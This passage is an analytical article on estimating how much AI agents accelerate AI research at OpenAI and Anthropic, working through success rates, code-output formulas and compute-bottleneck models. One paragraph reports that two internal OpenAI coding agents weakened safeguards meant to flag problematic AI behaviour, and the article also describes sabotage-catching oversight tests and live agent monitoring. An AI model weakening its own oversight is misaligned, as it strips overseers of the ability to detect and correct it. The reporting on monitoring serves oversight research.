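These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. They also varied by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

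OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Suppose researchers delegate only these two types of task, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other type. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

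OpenAI's September figures leave out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If a flawed analysis is harder to spot than a failed bug fix, the remaining sessions overrepresent work that is easy to check, which is probably also the work that agents do best.

Turning a success rate into a task speedup requires knowing how much human time each attempt takes. Suppose a researcher delegates tasks that would take her three hours each. She spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, and if it fails, she does the whole task herself. With a success rate of *p*, the average time she spends on a task is

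0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 3 hours.

At March's success rate of 23%, this is 2.81 hours, a task speedup of 1.07. At October's 46%, it is 2.12 hours, a speedup of 1.42. Doubling the success rate turned a negligible gain into a useful one. But if instructing the agent and checking its work takes an hour, the speedups fall to 0.91 and 1.15, so in March she would have been faster without the agent. In practice, many of the failed attempts would need only a hint, so these speedups are too low. OpenAI's success rates don't include the time people spent on instructing and checking, and METR's first trial showed how much that time can matter.

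### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much of it they left to AI. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely on its own).

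In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by how much of people's working time they take up.

The jump from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how quickly Claude's share of the work grew. A slight increase in its share of many tasks between February and August could have moved them all past the threshold for "most of the work" at about the same time. Claude also supplied the ratings, and nobody outside the company has published a check on whether it overstates its role.

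The share of work that Claude leads doesn't translate directly into uplift. If that 26% took people no time and the other 74% took as long as before, researchers would get 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much done. But people still supervise Claude's part, which lowers the figure, and AI helps with much of the rest, which raises it. A more basic objection to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, made in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude takes on a lot of new, low-value work, its share rises even though the company's research hardly speeds up.

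Research could also speed up a lot while the share barely moves. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that has automated almost everything except one activity, such as setting research direction, which slows down all the rest. Its measures of automation would be high, but progress might not be much faster. Automating that last activity could then speed up progress dramatically, although the measures would rise only slightly.

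### Fourteen proposed metrics

Because any single metric can mislead in this way, Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that companies track 14 metrics together. Some measure how far AI has automated research and how fast AI is improving. Others measure oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research that AI does. Chan and colleagues also rated how sensitive each metric would be for a company.

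| Metric | What the company would record | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as reproducing a paper or choosing ideas | Low |
| Team comparisons | How people, AI, and people with AI do on the same tasks | Low to moderate |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Signs of deception, sabotage or cheating in AI models | Low to moderate |
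| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Low to moderate |
| Staff views | Researchers' own reports of AI use and productivity | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's role in decisions such as starting a large training run | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, logged by software | Low to moderate |
| Defects | Share of AI-generated work with errors, by how closely people reviewed it | Moderate to high |
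| Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI trying to undermine the research | Moderate to high |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and how their performance varies | Moderate to high |
| Compute use | Division of compute among training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a share of all research spending | Moderate |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high |

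Of these measures, compute efficiency is the closest to a research outcome. It measures AI progress directly, but it doesn't show whether a gain came from AI, new staff or larger experiments.

Automation would shift the metrics for time and money. Researchers would spend less of their week writing code and more of it directing agents and checking their work. More of the company's compute would go to its own agents, and compute would make up a growing share of research spending. Each shift can have other causes. Compute's share of spending, for example, also rises when chips become more expensive or a company decides on a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to look at the shifts side by side.

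AI companies already publish several of the 14 metrics, at least in part. Even before the proposal, their reports commonly included scores on research tests and misalignment tests, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published staff surveys. Anthropic has also released figures on its compute use for a single week in July 2026, even though compute use is one of only two metrics rated highly sensitive. According to IT之家, the company warned that the share of compute going to safety research doesn't show how much effort it puts into safety, since such work usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

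One section of OpenAI's November report covers how researchers allocate their time, and another compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour. The first divides work by research area instead of by activity, so it differs from the proposed metric. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September. OpenAI describes the tally as a proxy for where effort went, not a full count of hours. The comparison with labour costs is narrower than the capital share, which would include all the compute used for research.

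The companies have published examples and partial counts of subversion. In October, OpenAI described how two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Separate, later checks flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A blocked action may be a mistake rather than subversion, so these figures don't amount to the record of incidents and their severity that Chan and colleagues proposed.

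The defect rate would be the most useful addition for judging uplift, because it would help show whether eight times as much code also means eight times as many errors to find later. Anthropic's three published measurements cover AI-led work, the oversight of agents, and compute, but not defects. OpenAI's November report has no section on defects either. Chan and colleagues expect companies to find such data awkward to share, because it could expose weak quality control. It is also hard to collect, since people and AI often write parts of the same change and some errors surface only much later.

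Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' own counts. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate how much it has automated to avoid government intervention, while one that sells coding agents has a reason to overstate it. They suggest that independent organisations check the figures or collect the data themselves. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access to internal data, and have them monitor metrics like the ones it published.

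## Working out research output from code output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff get done if they merge eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. Kwa starts by assuming that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which probably makes the estimate too high, and that AI speeds up nothing except coding, which makes it too low.

### The simplest formula

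Research takes code and also other work, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. The simplest production function for combining them, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has the same form as Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute:

research output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

If code output rises by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same, researcher uplift is M^s, where s is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets s at 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. With that value, an eightfold rise in code output gives a researcher uplift of 2.83.

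The formula gives diminishing returns. Each doubling of code raises research output by 41%, so an eightfold increase raises it 2.83-fold. With that increase, the researcher from the first section, who codes for 20 of her 40 hours, would write eight times as much code in those 20 hours and produce the same amount as before in the other 20.

Under this formula, extra code can replace some of the other work, so she can more than double her output, which was impossible with a fixed mix of work. For example, she might test five variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which is 1 in the simple formula.

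### How researchers move their time

Kwa's general formula allows any elasticity σ:

U = [s·g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is researcher uplift and g is how many times faster an hour of coding goes with AI. (At σ = 1 this formula breaks down and the simple one replaces it.) Anthropic has published how much code its staff merge, not how fast they write it. The two differ because people change how long they spend coding once it gets cheaper. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, the quantities are linked by

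M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and a chosen σ, the two equations determine g and U.

Suppose σ is 0.5, meaning more code is of limited use without more of the other work. The equations then give a coding speedup of 23.3. Our researcher cuts her coding from 20 hours to just under 7, or 17% of her week, and still writes eight times as much code. This leaves her 33 hours for everything else, so she does 1.66 times as much of it. At this elasticity, with equal time shares at the start, research output is multiplied by the harmonic mean of the two factors: 2 ÷ (1/8 + 1/1.66) = 2.75.

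Now suppose σ is 2, so that code can easily replace other work. She moves her time towards coding, which now takes 83% of her week, or 33 hours, and does only a third as much other work as before. Because she spends longer coding, AI needs to make her coding only 4.8 times as fast for her to write eight times as much code. The general formula reduces to 0.5 × 4.83 + 0.5, which gives an uplift of 2.91.

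### Why the elasticity hardly matters at a factor of eight

These weeks are very different, but their uplifts are only 6% apart. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive chart that goes with the note, attributes this to two effects that cancel. When the elasticity is lower, coding must have sped up more to produce eight times the code, but the extra code adds less value.

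Kwa derives an approximation for values of σ near 1:

change in ln U ≈ s(1 − s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M is 2, which means a code factor of e², or about 7.4. At a factor of 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes the uplift by about 2%. Anthropic's figure just happens to lie close to the point where the effects cancel. Applying the same equations to other code factors shows how much this coincidence helps:

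| Code factor | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Anthropic, late 2025) | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 8 (Anthropic, spring 2026) | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 30 (hypothetical) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

If code output keeps growing, the method will therefore give much vaguer answers.

Kwa still considers the amount of code a better starting point than coding speed. If Anthropic knew only that coding was eight times as fast, the uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. The bounds in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) give a widest possible range of 1.8 to 8 here. The amount of code narrows this range because it also reflects how much time researchers thought coding was worth.

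It also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck, where σ is 0 and code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, our researcher would have 40 hours for the other work instead of 20, so she would do twice as much of it and need twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa doubts any elasticity below 0.5. At 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring the share of time researchers spend coding, because a share that had hardly changed would point to an elasticity near 1.

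One reader argued that someone who is sure that code can't replace much other work could instead conclude that researchers are spending their time badly. Under a strict bottleneck, at most a quarter of the code could be useful. Kwa's equations can't be used to choose between the two readings, because they assume that researchers use their time well.

Cunningham also warns that a single elasticity may not hold across such a large change. If gold became as cheap as lead, people would make many things from it that they now make from steel. Their behaviour at today's price gives little idea of how much gold they would use then, or how much better off they would be. Similarly, researchers may put the eighth batch of code to quite different uses from the second.

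### How much rests on the coding share

The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI matters far more than the elasticity. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 throughout but writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it. With eight times as much code, the equations give:

| Time spent coding before AI | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
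| A third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 2.75 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

An infrastructure engineer might belong in the bottom row, and a senior researcher who mostly reads results and plans experiments in the top one. The 0.5 comes from asking around, so the 2.83 is much less certain than it seems from how little it changes under different elasticities. Calendars or activity logs from before 2025 would help more than any refinement of the formula.

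### Routine and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing the code that controls a large training run, and such a script is usually worth less per line. Kwa's second model therefore separates routine from high-stakes code. It assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on routine code, and neither type easily replaces the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Coding as a whole stays at half of researchers' time.

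Suppose our researcher used to split her 20 hours of coding equally between routine and high-stakes code. To write eight times as many lines in total, she must write routine code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. She now spends about 5 hours on routine code and 15 on high-stakes code, so she writes 11.8 times as much routine code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code as before. Her combined code is worth 6.2 times as much as her old code, and her uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

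| Routine share of coding time before AI | Speedup on routine code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Uplift in Kwa's model | Uplift after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The last column corrects an inconsistency between two of Kwa's formulas. The formula for how researchers spend their time treats the split before AI as the best one, but the formula for the value of code implies a different best split unless both types of code took equal time. (Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.) Rescaling the value formula to fit the split before AI reverses the order of the rows. The new order makes more sense, because a researcher whose code was nearly all routine should gain the most from AI that is best at routine code. The overall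 range hardly changes, from 2.3–2.7 to 2.4–2.8.

The uplift would be lower in a more extreme case, where AI speeds up a small slice of routine code more than twentyfold and hardly helps with anything else. Kwa thinks this is implausible because Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand and because respondents to METR's survey put their uplift at around 2. The survey is the weaker evidence, since self-reports may be too high.

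### Whether AI writes longer code

If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, eight times as many lines amount to four times as much real code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's 2025 trial. Among the ten developers who finished pull requests both with and without AI allowed, the pull requests with AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines (a 95% interval). Kwa's central estimate, described as sketchy in the note, is 1.83. Using it reduces the code factor to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1 in the simple formula, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 in the version with two types of code. However, the trial's tools are long out of date, and some of the extra lines may have been useful additions.

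In a later study of the firm that ordered its developers to double their output, He et al. estimate that AI multiplied the number of lines each developer changed by about 2.2, but the number of pull requests by only 1.8. Pull requests that the firm labelled as written by AI changed about 56% more lines than others. The number of files in each pull request stayed the same. The extra lines could mean that AI writes wordier code or that each change does more. The share of new features did grow, which fits the second explanation.

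Studies that compare AI-written code with human code disagree even about the direction of the differences. In *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents' pull requests score 1.87 times as high as people's on a measure of repeated code, and people also delete more lines. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports more comments in AI-written files but more duplication between files in human code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), the AI-written code has only about half as many lines as the human code. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the AI left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on inputs. Code without these does less, so a fair comparison of length needs two pieces of code that do the same thing.

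A reader of Kwa's note guessed that AI writes 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, or 50% to 100% more counting instruction files for agents and poor tests that no person would have written. The reader added that people tidy up production code but are less likely to do so with research code. A reply put the range at 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines and proposed an experiment in which AI deletes as many lines as it can from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does. If the AI code shrinks much more, it was wordier. The experiment would be well worth doing, because the ends of the reply's range give uplifts of 2.5 and 1.8 in the simple formula.

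Kwa's main argument against a larger correction is about timing. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, when code output was 2.5 times the old level. Output then more than tripled in two quarters, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier, so wordiness would explain little of the later rise. But Kwa concedes that when coding gets very fast, researchers may stop reading the code and so no longer trim it.

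### Code that adds little to research

Concise code can also have little value. The formulas already allow for some of this, because in them each extra line adds less than the one before. Kwa would apply a further discount only if researchers write more low-value code than the formulas predict.

METR (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks matters for a researcher who spends half her time coding. If AI makes her coding eight times as fast, her old mix of work would take 22.5 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.8. If she keeps coding for 20 hours, her new mix would have taken 180 hours without AI, which looks like an uplift of 4.5. The value of her output rises by a factor between the two, which is 2.83 in the simple formula.

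Kwa thinks uplift may be higher than 2.8, partly because Anthropic's staff put their gain at about 4 in March, which Kwa takes as a hint that AI helps with more than code. But staff who estimated how long their current work would take by hand could arrive at 4 even if AI helped only with coding. Anthropic did ask about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, but such projects can still contain plenty of code that nobody would have written by hand.

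Anthropic counts only merged code, which filters out some of the waste. A reader of Redwood Research's blog questioned whether the objection about low-value code applies to code committed to a company's main repositories. The filter does seem to matter elsewhere. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* quotes Financial Times figures showing that programmers created or edited almost 300% more files but submitted only 150% more work for review. Releases rose by much less than that, so the filter doesn't catch all the waste.

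Another reader pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code. That code may be very valuable to the company without speeding up its next model. Anthropic's article includes an example of useful work that isn't obviously research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. Kwa acknowledges that if the gains are concentrated in jobs outside research, research has sped up less than the calculation implies.

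A third reader, who builds software with agents, said their team was short of good product ideas. The team could now test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. If AI research is similar, an eightfold rise in code could come with only a small rise in discoveries.

### Coding because it is fun

All of Kwa's formulas assume that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. But researchers can only act on how much they *think* AI helps, and METR's first trial showed how wrong that impression can be. They may also code more because coding has become more enjoyable. The reader who mentioned products suspected that companies' attention to code counts encourages people to produce more code, though Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code.

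Suppose AI makes our researcher's coding 5.3 times as fast, and she enjoys it enough to code for 30 hours a week instead of 20. She writes eight times as much code but has only 10 hours left for other work, half as much as before. If the simple formula for combining code and other work is right, her output is multiplied by the square root of 8 × 0.5, which is 2. If she had kept her old hours, it would have been multiplied by 2.3.

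An analyst who knew only about the eightfold rise would estimate 2.83. Measuring how the researcher spends her time wouldn't help, because in Kwa's equations the extra hours would imply that code replaces other work well, which would raise the estimate slightly, to almost 2.9. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as uplift grows.

### Who wrote the extra code

The firm with the doubling target offers some support for Kwa's view that changes in who counts as a contributor don't explain the rise. There, He and colleagues found that pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold overall and 2.15-fold among the 246 developers active at both the start and the end, so turnover didn't cause the increase. Managers gained the most from adopting AI, probably because many had written little code before. Anthropic's article doesn't compare the same people over time.

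The uplift estimate also depends on how evenly the extra code is spread across staff. Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to its "typical engineer", but Kwa notes that the figure is an average over contributors and needn't hold for the median one. Suppose half of the staff merge 15 times as much code as before and the other half merge the same amount. The average is still eight, but the simple formula gives uplifts of 3.9 and 1, which average 2.4. He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their pull requests and the lightest users saw no increase.

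### The dispute over 2

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than double researchers' output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5. In Kwa's view, an uplift below 2 would require very large effects from wordiness, useless code or badly spent time. In the simple formula, however, two moderate discounts lower the uplift to 2 if AI code is 1.4 times as long as it needs to be and 30% of the real code is worthless.

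According to a warning in the note, others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that code of very low value accounts for a further factor of about 2, which leaves around 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about which people the average covers.

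Both estimates leave out any help AI gives with the other half of the job. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, as Kwa supposes in one example, the estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.2 and Rush's estimate of 1.6 rises to 1.8.

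## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

If coding agents give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of 2.83, the figure from Kwa's simplest formula, the company's software will still improve less than 2.83 times as fast, because working faster doesn't give them more compute for experiments. The progress multiplier depends on how labour and experiment compute combine.

### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

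Kwa and Tadepalli both use the formula that Ryan Greenblatt set out on Redwood Research's blog in April 2026. Greenblatt starts from a case where the answer is fairly clear. If everyone at a company worked X times faster and also had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times faster. (This ignores the fact that extra chips mostly let a company run more experiments at once, rather than finish each one sooner. Greenblatt doesn't think it matters much.)

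The harder question is how much of that gain comes from labour alone. Greenblatt's best guess is:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by some factor multiplies the pace by the same factor. If only labour is multiplied by 2.83, the pace is multiplied by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), which is about 3.5. Each doubling of uplift adds 46% to the pace, so a tenfold uplift makes research only 3.5 times as fast.

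In practice, companies also keep buying chips. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold a year under this formula. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as high. The progress multiplier would still be 2, because the remaining factor of 2.55 comes from the added chips. Software wouldn't improve 5.1 times as fast, because improvements get harder to find.

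### From software to all of AI progress

One more step leads from software progress to capabilities progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. If software normally provides a share s of the growth and AI multiplies software progress by m, capabilities progress becomes

s × m + (1 − s)

times as fast. The example in the first section took s as one half, but Greenblatt thinks it is about two thirds. With that share, an uplift of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and capabilities progress about 1.75 times as fast.

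These results are easy to mix up because some describe software progress and others describe capabilities progress. An uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast, but capabilities progress only 1.5 times as fast. An uplift of 4 makes capabilities progress 1.75 times as fast. Kwa writes that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration would not trigger until uplift reached about 3.5. But the threshold concerns a doubling of overall progress, and Greenblatt calculates that this requires an uplift of about 5.3, since software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

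Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents too, and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a big difference:

| Labour exponent | Progress multiplier at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles capabilities progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's April estimate that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40 doesn't fit anywhere in this table. If two thirds of progress comes from software, the estimate implies a labour exponent of about 0.25.

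### When people can't replace chips

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more labour always helps, however scarce chips become. Many people doubt this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts compute bottlenecks among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more hardware. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that if thinking became abundant, the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

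The production function in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for any elasticity σ. With compute fixed and Greenblatt's weights, it becomes

m = [0.45 + 0.55 × U^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where U is researcher uplift and m is the progress multiplier. (At σ = 1, Greenblatt's rule applies instead.)

| Elasticity | Multiplier at an uplift of 2.83 | Multiplier at an uplift of 10 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Highest possible multiplier |
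|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 3.5 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.0 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.22 | Impossible | 1.22 |

For small uplifts, all four rows give about the same result. Researchers who work 10% faster speed up software progress by about 5% whatever the elasticity, so data from the early days of AI assistance couldn't reveal a bottleneck. At an uplift of 10x, the rows differ by a factor of three.

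This is why METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, bears on the argument about compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that a speed-up of about two from labour alone rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, but not bottlenecks that appear a little later. The table supports both claims. The AI Futures Project attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up of capabilities progress to AI, which requires software progress to be about 2.05 times as fast. That is impossible with an elasticity of 0.2. It is possible with an elasticity of 0.5 and an uplift of about 15, but Anthropic would then be close to the ceiling and could expect little further speed-up from faster researchers.

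*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland) uses a thought experiment to argue against tight bottlenecks. It compares today's leading AI companies with a hypothetical company that has the same total compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

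The argument has force, but it assumes that the returns to labour are similar above and below today's level. With an elasticity of 0.5, making researchers ten times slower would cut the pace of progress to 17% of today's, while making them ten times faster would only double it. Someone who believes in bottlenecks can therefore agree that the slow company would do terribly and still expect the fast one to gain little.

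### Working faster and having more workers

Greenblatt calls the labour in his rule "serial", meaning that each person does everything faster. He considers this much more useful than "parallel" labour, meaning more people of the same quality. One reason is that extra people can't start on the second step of an idea until somebody has finished the first.

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working 30 times faster would make about 7 times the progress, and that having 30 times as many people would multiply progress by a further factor of only 3. These estimates correspond to exponents of about 0.55 and 0.32. The first matches Greenblatt's exponent almost exactly, but this is weak confirmation, since Lifland and Greenblatt work on these questions together.

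With these exponents, making everyone ten times faster is worth as much as employing about 50 times as many people. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved its recent acceleration by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

This distinction matters when estimating a speedup from the amount of work agents do. OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher in the autumn of 2026. Even if every agent were as good as a researcher, that would be like having 6.7 times as many workers, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast with an exponent of 0.32. Treating 6.7 as an uplift in Greenblatt's rule would instead give 2.8.

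### Engineering and the choice of experiments

The rule also requires an uplift for all research labour, but most measurements are of engineering. In early April 2026, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times faster would be, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. His definition of engineering includes writing code, deciding how to structure it and meeting other engineers. But he thought AI was making overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

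Most of the gap comes from the steps above, but a new discount applies first because engineering is only part of what researchers do. Greenblatt has accounted for this elsewhere by raising the engineering speedup to the power 0.7. An engineering speedup of 1.6 then gives a researcher uplift of 1.39, which makes software progress 1.20 times as fast and capabilities progress 1.13 times as fast. This is slightly below his range, as we would expect if AI also helped a little with the rest of researchers' work.

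The rest of the work includes choosing experiments, where uplift could have a much larger effect. Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. If AI helps researchers choose well enough to raise that to one in 10, software progress doubles on the same chips. Researchers who only worked faster would need an uplift of 3.5 to achieve this. In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", which would mean it had hardly begun to benefit from better choices.

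The AI Futures Project's model treats the two kinds of help separately, as automated coding and research taste. Since August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model has also simulated the training run a company needs before it can benefit from software improvements. This addition makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Greenblatt describes his rule as a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants. As he understands the full model, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 8, compared with 5.3 in his rule. If software provides two thirds of progress in both, the full model's figure corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.44, compared with 0.55 in his rule.

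METR's assessment suggests that AI's research taste may already matter. After it came out, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median case, AI's research taste in September already matched that of a median researcher. This is the level of taste the model requires to fit METR's result, not a measurement of taste. The model may require it only because it underestimates the effect of automated coding.

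### Cotra's calculation in reverse

After METR's assessment, forecasters could also use the formula to work backward from the pace of progress to the uplift needed to produce it. Cotra did this in November 2026, starting from a doubling of capabilities progress.

Cotra first works out how much faster software must be improving. Training compute provides some of the growth and AI doesn't speed that part up, so software progress has to more than double. She puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to software providing between two thirds and half of normal progress. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

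Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, with an exponent of 0.5 for each. Uplift is then the square of the software speed-up, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. (At the bottom of this range, software progress has only doubled, and capabilities progress hasn't quite.)

Finally, she allows for the fact that researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists usually describe this with an equation that also appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025):

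dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the research effort going into them, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. As A rises, effort must keep growing to hold that rate steady. Before AI helped much, the additional effort came from hiring and new chips. When progress speeds up, A rises faster, so effort must also grow faster, and most of the additional effort has to come from AI. Cotra concludes that the uplift needed today, after several months of faster progress, might be about 10.

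She doesn't derive the 10 in detail, but a rough calculation shows it is reasonable. Suppose experiment compute triples every year while the number of researchers stays the same. With an exponent of 0.5, research effort grows each year by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. If that growth was just enough to keep software progress steady, each year's worth of normal progress makes further improvements 1.73 times as hard to find.

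If software improves at 2.5 times the normal pace for three and a half months, it gains almost nine months' worth of progress, about five more than usual, and improvements become 1.27 times as hard to find as they would otherwise be. To keep up the pace, AI then has to multiply research effort by 2.5 × 1.27, or 3.2, which takes an uplift of about 10, the square of 3.2. After a full year at that pace, the required uplift is more than 30. If hiring also helped to keep progress steady in the past, improvements get harder to find more quickly than this, and the required uplift rises sooner.

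The calculation also shows why one has to be careful with the word "multiplier". In this example, software improves 2.5 times as fast as it used to, but the progress multiplier is 3.2 because the comparison is with a company without AI today, which would be progressing more slowly than before.

### Why a doubling takes 3.5 or 10

Kwa's 3.5 and Cotra's 10 both answer the question of how much faster researchers must work to double progress. Changing one assumption at a time leads from the first answer to the second:

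| Assumptions | How much faster software must improve | Labour exponent | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress doubles | 2 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Capabilities progress doubles, and two thirds of it normally comes from software | 2.5 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| The same, with labour and compute equally important | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| The same, after improvements have become 1.27 times as hard to find | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

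The first change multiplies the answer by about 1.5, the second by 1.2 and the third by 1.6. The exponents, which people argue about most, matter least here because Cotra and Greenblatt chose similar ones. Most of the difference arises because Cotra doubles a different quantity and asks about a company that has been moving fast for months, while Greenblatt deliberately leaves diminishing returns out of his rule.

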